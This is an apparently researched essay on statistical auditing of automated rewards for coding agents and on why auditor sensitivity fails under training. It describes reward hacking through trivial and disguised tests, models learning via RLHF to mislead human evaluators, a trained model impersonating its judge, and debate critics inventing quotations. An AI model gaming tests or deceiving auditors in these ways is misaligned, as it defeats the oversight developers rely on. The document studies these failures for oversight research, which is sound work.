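With the best weight, the automated labels never make the estimate less precise than the audits alone. For trivial tests $\lambda^{*}$ is only about 0.21, because almost every program passes and passing is weak evidence that a program is correct. The standard error for those runs is then about 0.09, no better than the 20 audits alone would give. For thorough tests the weight is close to 1, and the automated labels reduce the standard error from 0.011 to about 0.002 when trivial tests are rare.

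The automated labels are therefore most useful for the actions that least need correcting. In practice this difference will usually be smaller. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with another correction method, DSL, on four collections of short texts. On average, both came closer to the results from full expert labelling than a small number of expert labels alone did. DSL usually did better, but its results varied more between collections.

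Dorner and colleagues found a limit to how many audits such methods can save. If $r$ is the correlation between the automated score and the audited one, developers still need at least a fraction $1-r^2$ of the audits they would need without automated scores, however many of those scores they have. For trivial tests $r$ is about 0.11, so 20 audits combined with unlimited automated scores are equivalent to about 20.3 audits alone.

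Their main theorem shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, $r^2$ is at most one half, so no method that gives unbiased estimates can save more than half of the trusted labels. This is a problem for anyone using an older model to assess a new one. In experiments on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the savings were usually less than half, and exceeded it only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

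If the agent has become more capable than its judge, 2,000 audits combined with any number of automated labels are at most as informative as 4,000 audits alone. At the assumed price, the automated labels therefore save at most $60,000. But the theorem is about estimating a single average, and a foresight model must also learn how success varies between thousands of situations. The automated labels may help it recognise those situations even where they are poor evidence of success.

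Automated labels can need correction even when the check and its auditors agree on most runs. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can still score one model 10 percentage points too high and another 10 points too low, so it can reliably rank two models only if they are more than 20 points apart. The planning case is more extreme. When trivial tests are rare, the check and the auditors agree on 99.25% of runs, yet the automated value for trivial tests is too high by 0.75, because all the disagreements are in the 1% of runs with trivial tests.

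### Choosing which runs to audit

When trivial tests are rare, about 1,980 of the 2,000 random audits go to runs with thorough tests, which contain no hacks. Suppose developers suspect trivial tests and audit each of the 1,000 runs that have them with a probability of one half. That uses about 500 audits and leaves about 1,500 for the other 99,000 runs, a rate of about 1.5%.

An audited hack after trivial tests now gets the label $1+2\times(0-1)=-1$ instead of −49. The audits should find about 375 hacks, so the cost per hack found falls from $4,000 to $160. The estimate for trivial tests has a standard error of about 0.03 using the label formula and 0.02 using the hack share. If the audits of thorough-test runs find no hacks, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.2% of those runs are hacks.

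Developers need to record the probability $p$ that each run is audited. Hacks make up 19% of the 2,000 audited runs in this plan, but only 0.75% of all runs, so ignoring the probabilities would overestimate hacking by a factor of 25. Weighting each of the 375 hacks by $1/p=2$ recovers the true total of 750. An auditor who picks out runs that look suspicious may find plenty of hacks, but the formula can't correct for that selection because those runs have no known $p$.

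Every run should also have some chance of being audited, because audits can't correct the labels of a kind of run they never reach. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, prove a related result for platforms that rank language models by people's preferences. A better judge reduces the amount of random sampling a platform needs for a given precision, and using the smaller amount cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in their synthetic experiments. But unless the judge is perfect, the platform can't let random sampling shrink toward zero and still estimate every comparison reliably.

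Developers rarely know in advance which actions to suspect, so they have to learn it from earlier audits. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, propose a procedure for items that arrive one at a time:

1. Audit at a constant rate until there are at least 30 human labels.
2. From these, predict the human label of each new item and how uncertain that prediction is, measured by the label's standard deviation among similar items.
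3. Audit each new item with a probability proportional to that standard deviation, but never below a fixed minimum.
4. Correct for the unequal probabilities with the same weighting of $1/p$, and keep updating the predictions.

In the planning case, the standard deviation for accepted programs is zero after thorough tests and about 0.41 after trivial ones, where 21% of accepted programs are correct. Once the procedure had estimated these values, it would move nearly all its audits to accepted trivial-test runs and keep only the minimum elsewhere. An action whose accepted runs were all hacks would also need few audits, because the prediction would already be right. Gao and colleagues base the rule on uncertainty about the human label instead of the judges' own uncertainty or disagreement. This suits hacks because a check can accept them with full confidence.

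On Chatbot Arena data, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, the procedure needed about 870 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. Its error bounds also stay valid however often developers check the results, so developers can stop paying for audits as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when used this way.

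The procedure is designed to estimate one overall average, but a foresight model has to rank actions. A setup action that starts 1 run in 1,000 hardly affects the average, so a method designed only to estimate the average would tend to assign it few audits. Random audits can also miss its hacks entirely. With 100 trivial-test runs among the 100,000, there is a 22% chance that 2,000 random audits wouldn't include a single hack from those runs. Developers who care about rare actions could set a minimum number of audits for each kind of action before using a rule to distribute the rest.

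### A limit on the number of wrong labels

Developers could try to make nearly every individual label right instead of correcting averages. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a method that keeps the share of wrong labels below a chosen limit, such as 5%, with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It needs a predicted label for each item and a score for how uncertain the prediction is. Experts first label a small random sample, which shows how quickly errors build up as uncertainty rises. The method then picks an uncertainty threshold, keeps the predicted labels below it and sends the remaining items to the experts.

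With a limit of 5%, this saved between 14% and 60% of the expert labels on five collections of texts and images. The saving was lowest, at 14%, when GPT-4o judged the political bias of news articles. Sending each article to whichever of two language models seemed more reliable on it raised the saving to 42%, though the second model alone saved 8%.

Cutting audits by 60% would still leave 40,000 in the planning case, at a cost of $1.2 million. When the two actions are equally common, the check mislabels 37,500 runs. The limit is 5,000 mislabeled runs, so at least 32,500 need an audit. Correcting an average takes far fewer audits because one audited hack can represent 49 others that keep their wrong labels.

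When trivial tests are rare, the guarantee has the opposite weakness. The automated labels are wrong on only 0.75% of runs, well within the limit, so the method can keep all of them once the initial sample has confirmed this. A foresight model fitted to these labels would still value trivial tests at close to 0.95, even though the labels would meet the guarantee.

Applying the limit to each action separately would prevent this, but at least 700 of the 1,000 trivial-test runs would then need an audit, at a cost of $21,000. In a related method, Candès and colleagues adjust the uncertainty scores within groups of items, because a model may be overconfident about one group and underconfident about another. Grouping the news articles by the leanings of their source raised the saving from 13.7% to 16.7%, but the guarantee still applies to the whole collection, not to each group.

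### Learning where the check fails

A real agent can take far more than two kinds of action, too many for 2,000 audits to cover. If there were 5,000 kinds, most would get no audit. Developers then need a model that learns what hacks look like from the audited runs and generalises to the unaudited kinds.

*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a close parallel in robotics. A model generates a video of what would happen if a robot carried out a short series of movements, and a reward model scores the video, much as a foresight model scores an action. Because a grasp that looks secure in the video may slip in reality, the researchers also executed the movements in a simulator and scored what happened. They collected 32,000 pairs of imagined and simulated results.

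They then trained a second model, the auditor, to recognise large overestimates. A pair counted as a mismatch if, on a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted score was at least 0.58, the score after execution was at most 0.42 and the gap was at least 0.20. The auditor uses only the reward model's predictions, their uncertainty and some basic measurements of the imagined video, so it can be applied to movements that nobody has executed.

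In the test, the reward model preferred a proposed series of movements to the existing training example in 310 situations, and 23 of these were mismatches. The auditor distinguished the mismatches from the rest with an AUC of 0.77. Mismatches made up 22.6% of the fifth it rated riskiest and 1.6% of the fifth it rated safest. When the researchers kept the 111 proposals with the lowest risk, 58 were better than the examples they replaced, compared with 47 when they kept the 111 with the largest predicted advantage.

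The effect on the trained robot policy was modest. Training on the existing examples alone gave a success rate of 73.25% in simulation. Replacing examples whenever the reward model predicted a clear improvement gave 74.78%, and also requiring the auditor's approval gave 76.25%. On videos of a real robot, using the auditor to select attempts raised the number that finished the task without collisions or other faults from 35 to 42 out of 60.

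The auditor filters out bad predictions but doesn't correct the ones it lets through. Even with both conditions in place, 59 of 111 replacements were worse than the original examples. The researchers also don't establish how much new execution data the auditor would need when the robot's policy or its candidate movements change. A coding agent's hacks also change during training, so the same question applies to a model of those hacks.

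In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) present a method that learns where a language-model judge agrees with people, applies that to similar cases and sends uncertain ones to human reviewers. They also warn that if the cases trusted at the start come from the judge itself or from a biased set of human labels, this kind of procedure can preserve the original bias and even amplify it.

Random audits can protect against such mistakes. In the label formula, $f$ can be the automated label or any other prediction made without looking at the run's own audit, including one that already allows for hacks. Of the accepted programs that follow trivial tests, 79% are hacks. Suppose a learned model underestimates this and predicts 40%. If developers simply trust it, each of these programs counts as 0.60 of a success, and the value of trivial tests is $0.95\times0.60=0.57$. That is just below the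 0.60 for thorough tests, but 0.37 of it is leakage.

If developers use the same 0.60 as $f$ and audit at random, the expected value is 0.20 again. An audited hack gets the label $0.60+50\times(0-0.60)=-29.4$, and an audited correct program gets 20.6. The learned model's error no longer biases the result. With 1,000 trivial-test runs, the prediction still reduces the standard error from 0.19 to 0.12. A model that predicted the 79% correctly would reduce it to 0.09. Developers can therefore use a learned model of hacks before they know how good it is, as long as they keep auditing some runs at random.

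### Leakage left by each method

The table gives the expected leakage in the value of trivial tests, with one standard error after the ± sign. Trivial tests rank below thorough ones when the leakage is under 0.40. The targeted plan assigns 1,500 audits to trivial-test runs when the actions are equally common and 500 when trivial tests are rare. The figures assume perfect audits, so any hack that auditors miss would increase the leakage.

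| Method | Audits | Leakage, actions equally common | Leakage, trivial tests 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated labels only | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Relabelling only the hacks that audits catch | 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One error rate for all the data | 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Separate error rate for each action | 2,000 | 0 ± 0.11 | often undefined |
| $f+(a/p)(C-f)$ with the automated label as $f$ | 2,000 | 0 ± 0.03 | 0 ± 0.19 |
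| The same formula with an accurate model of hacks as $f$ | 2,000 | 0 ± 0.01 | 0 ± 0.09 |
| Subtracting each action's audited hack share | 2,000 | 0 ± 0.01 | 0 ± 0.10 |
| Audited runs alone, ignoring automated labels | 2,000 | 0 ± 0.01 | 0 ± 0.09 |
| Audited hack share with targeted audits | 2,000 | 0 ± 0.01 | 0 ± 0.02 |
| Auditing every run | 100,000 | 0 | 0 ± 0.01 |

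## When the auditor is wrong

Those figures assume perfect audits. If auditors recognise only a share $d$ of hacks (their sensitivity), the missed ones still count as successes, and the fitted value of trivial tests is

$$0.20+0.75(1-d)$$

Thorough tests keep their value of 0.60 because no hacks follow them. They rank first only if auditors catch more than about 47% of the hacks they examine, which is the sensitivity $d$ at which $0.75(1-d)$ falls below 0.40. Trivial tests score 0.275 when sensitivity is 90% and 0.725 when it is 30%.

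A missed hack keeps the label 1, as does an unaudited one when developers relabel only the hacks they catch. That is why those developers needed an audit rate of 47%. Weighting can make up for a low audit rate, but not for low sensitivity. If auditors recognise 30% of hacks, auditing all 100,000 runs gives a very precise but wrong estimate of 0.725.

Auditors must catch more hacks when the two actions are closer in real value. If the better action has a real advantage of $\Delta$ and a share $h$ of runs with the worse action end in hacks, the share of hacks auditors catch, $d$, must exceed $1-\Delta/h$. With an advantage of 0.10 instead of 0.40, auditors would have to catch 87% of hacks. If auditors wrongly reject 10% of correct programs after either action, the 0.40 advantage shrinks to 0.36 and the share of hacks they must catch rises to 52%.

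### Why sensitivity can fall during training

Developers could measure sensitivity by slipping known hacks into the cases auditors review and counting how many they catch. Suppose the agent can write trivial tests in two ways. Plain tests usually lead to a program that just returns "True", and auditors catch 90% of those hacks. Disguised tests use triangles of many shapes and lead to a long program that does some geometry and then returns "True" regardless of the result, and auditors catch 10% of those.

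If four in five trivial-test runs use the plain version, overall sensitivity is 74%, which is above 47%. But a foresight model can learn a separate value for each version.

| First action | Audit sensitivity | Fitted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Plain trivial tests | 90% | 0.275 | 0.20 |
| Disguised trivial tests | 10% | 0.875 | 0.20 |

An agent rewarded with these values learns to write disguised tests. Overall sensitivity then drops to 10%, even though auditors are no worse at recognising either kind of hack. The agent needn't intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever auditors accept.

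More verdicts from the same auditors won't reveal whether some approved runs are hacks. An auditor who accepts all correct work and some hacks fits the definition of a verifier in Moya and colleagues' proof, so the audit record looks the same either way.

### Evaluators misled after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training a language model can make people worse at evaluating its output. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model trains against a reward model that imitates people's judgements.

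In one task, the language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, the model wrote programs. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

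The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten, and both earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs. As an illustration, the last column applies the formula for trivial tests to the resulting sensitivity.

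| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted | Sensitivity | Value of trivial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59% → 35% | 0.51 → 0.69 |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53% → 30% | 0.55 → 0.73 |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70% → 52% | 0.42 → 0.56 |

In both question-answering conditions, sensitivity fell from above 47% to below it during training, so auditors would have ranked thorough tests first beforehand and second afterwards.

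Training barely changed how often the outputs were right, and the evaluators tried at least as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, the later program passed only 26.8% of the full tests, against 58.3% for the earlier one, but the earlier one failed the evaluator's first test. Training on true correctness instead led to wrong outputs that misled people far less often.

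### What later work changed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that neither reward model for the question-answering task received the passage. The language model received only the passage's opening, which in about 86% to 88% of examples didn't contain enough information to settle the answer. If a model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, it can raise its reward only by sounding persuasive. The programming task had a milder version of this fault, since about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

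The researchers reran the general-reward condition with the full passage, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while correctness fell. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the hacking did not return. That result doesn't support their claim that the missing text was the sole cause of the original hacking. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two conditions.

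A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. On that interpretation, the study provides little evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people, but it is still a warning about audits. The human evaluators had the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it.

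Other work broadly supports this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a shopping benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes one way this can happen. If people prefer answers that accept their premises, a reward model can learn to reward agreement, and training against it increases agreement with false premises.

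The clearest recent measurement comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge that set the rewards. The judge stayed the same throughout, and the researchers used the stored answers only to check its verdicts. During training, the verdicts became less reliable, and rewards rose while the trained model's accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Any measurement of the judge's sensitivity made at the start would have been badly out of date by then.

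### Errors towards acceptance and towards rejection

Auditors can err by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares the consequences of these two errors in a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A language model has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the program can check them all and list every smallest set of features that is enough to fix the decision.

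The true score rewards citing the features that matter and leaving out the rest. Suppose three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three plus five others. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8, so its F1 score is 0.55. A verifier that only checks whether the cited features are sufficient gives it the maximum score.

The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several faulty verifiers, while the exact verifier scored every explanation in the background. The model started with a true score of 0.73. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two training runs.

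| Verifier used in training | Direction of error | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | acceptance | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Ignores surplus features | acceptance | 0.69 |
| Checks only the allow or block decision | acceptance | 0.71 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | rejection | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | rejection | 0.68, 0.65 |
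| Misreads 30% of features at random | rejection | 0.64 |
| Has one rule missing | rejection | 0.88, 0.84 |

Under the sufficiency check, the model learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Padding was easy to learn and always rewarded. A check that wrongly rejects some good explanations wastes part of the training signal, but it doesn't push the model towards any particular bad behaviour. With the verifier that checked only the decision, nearly every explanation got the decision right and earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

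At the two higher rates of random misreading, the model finished below its starting score, so the researchers understate the harm when they say that misreading only dilutes learning. The missing rule lowered the scores a lot but did no clear harm, because the verifier still ranked most explanations in the right order.

This is why the researchers audit a verifier by its selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They measure it on prepared examples before any training, and also record whether the verifier scores too high or too low on average. In the original experiments, the loss of true score relative to exact training was roughly

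$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

where $s$ is the selection error, $u$ is the share of training steps that produce an update, and $\beta$ is 1.81 for verifiers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. With $s=0.2$ and $u=0.5$, the predicted loss is 0.18 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

They fitted this formula after the original runs had finished, so their replication with different software and a second model is a better test. The sufficiency check caused damage in all ten new runs, though in three the damage was within two standard errors of zero. Errors towards acceptance again did more damage for the same selection error. But the losses from the sufficiency check were much smaller, at 0.02 to 0.10 compared with about 0.22 originally, and the researchers could not explain why. The audit therefore identifies dangerous verifiers better than it predicts how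 much harm they will do.

One of the verifiers used a language model, Claude Haiku, to read which features each explanation cited. In a single run, training against this judge gave a true score of 0.865, about the same as the 0.871 average for exact training. The researchers had informally expected trouble because the judge gave higher scores than the exact verifier at the start of training, but on a held-out check its selection error was only 0.09 and it scored slightly too low on average. The judge's task was easy because it only had to identify the cited features, while the program still determined which features mattered. An auditor deciding whether a patch works has no such program to rely on.

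The study has other serious limits. No model had more than about four billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from one narrow, artificial family of tasks. When the researchers tried to train on 14 real access policies, the task was too easy to produce measurable damage. The original experiments included only one run each for the judge, the verifier that ignores surplus features, the decision-only verifier and two of the three rates of random misreading. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on grade-school mathematics in which random false rejections did more harm than random false acceptances.

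None of these experiments trained a foresight model, but the same distinction applies to one. If auditors wrongly reject the same share of good work after every action, all the true values shrink by the same proportion and keep their order. When auditors miss hacks, the values rise only for the actions that lead to those hacks.

### Treating doubtful cases as failures

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that developers err towards rejection when they have to choose. Suppose auditors confidently identify 40% of hacks but are unsure about another 30% of hacks and 10% of correct programs. If the doubtful programs count as successes, trivial tests score 0.65 and thorough tests 0.60. If they count as failures, the scores are about 0.41 and 0.54, which correctly ranks thorough tests higher.

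This requires no extra audits, but it mislabels some good work. It can also backfire. If thorough tests tend to produce longer programs and auditors doubt 40% of the correct long ones, thorough tests fall to 0.36, below trivial tests again. Unusual but correct solutions would be affected most, and the tests for coding agents already reject many of those.

Stricter verdicts can't catch a hack that the auditor confidently accepts. In the question-answering study, training made evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers with complete confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes accepting a model judge's confident verdicts and passing the rest on, but it warns that some confident verdicts are still wrong and that no automated judge should make important decisions alone.

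Keeping only the confident verdicts doesn't solve the problem either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology after reading a debate. Accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, but only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. At $30 per audit, each verdict kept would cost about $109, and a quarter of them would still be wrong. The runs kept would also be unrepresentative, as they are when developers discard cheating runs.

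### More time and better evidence

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two ways an audit can fail: the check itself can pass a false claim, or the person can carry out the check incorrectly. More time mainly helps with the second. The programmers who wrote extra tests were still misled because the program could pass the kind of tests they wrote.

Better evidence helps with the first. An auditor could have the full passage instead of an extract, a large set of hidden tests, or the agent's complete record of actions. In the loan task, the auditor has to judge the method as well as the decision, and so needs a second run with the nationality changed. An auditor who relies on the agent's own account is much worse off. The same paper notes that in earlier experiments where people consulted a single adviser, many of their errors arose because the adviser obscured the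 relevant evidence.

Raising the review time from 20 minutes to an hour would triple the cost of the audits. The money is well spent if auditors miss hacks because they haven't looked in the right place. Longer review is the only remedy here that can expose a hack nobody would recognise from the finished work, but someone has to think of the right check first.

### Independent second audits

Suppose each auditor catches 40% of hacks, and one rejection is enough to label a run a failure. If their mistakes are independent, two auditors catch 64% and three catch 78%. Two auditors cost $120,000 for 2,000 runs. False rejections also rise, from 10% with one auditor to 19% with two. A majority vote would be the wrong rule here, because with three auditors it catches only 35% of hacks.

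Auditors' mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose half the hacks are of a kind that any auditor catches 80% of the time, and nobody recognises the other half. One auditor catches 40% of all hacks, two catch 48%, and no number of auditors catches more than half.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Developers could use the same method to estimate how many hacks their auditors miss. If there are 100 hacks and two independent auditors each find 40, they should have about 16 in common, and the estimate is $40\times40/16=100$. But if neither auditor can recognise 50 of the hacks, and each finds 40 of the other 50, they should have about 32 in common, and the estimate is only 50. The method leaves out hacks that neither auditor can recognise, so a reassuring estimate doesn't show that there are no such hacks.

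Experiments suggest that second auditors should decide alone. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%. When people discussed the case in groups, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Adding model judges did not reliably help, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's verdict more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Adding a different kind of auditor therefore probably helps more than adding another of the same kind.

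### Debate

A critic can help an auditor by pointing out where to look. In Kenton and colleagues' version of debate, one copy of the model writes a solution and another argues that it is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share $r$ of votes that favour the solution, and the critic's reward is $1-r$.

With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver no longer lost accuracy after its peak. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training on the stored answers reached 77.3%. When the researchers weakened the judge, adding a reply from the solver made up for much of the loss.

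Debate needs more training steps, since only half the batch trains the solver and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter. It also adds a critic, a second model that can game the judge. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers capped it at 150 words, which can be too few to explain a subtle error. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and arithmetic mistakes. A critic that didn't train alongside the solver worked no better than no critic.

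The evidence that debate helps human judges is encouraging but modest. Carro and colleagues made sure that about half of their participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but questioning a single adviser, who might be defending the wrong answer, did not improve it. Model judges gained little from debate in most settings, and some did worse.

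Debate can help auditors catch a hack they would have missed, if the critic finds it and the auditor can confirm the critic's claim. A critic given only one slanted loan summary would have little evidence to cite. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic and the solver were also the same model, so the critic might miss the same faults as the solver. The researchers tested only mathematics problems with known answers, and they expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on problems without such answers.
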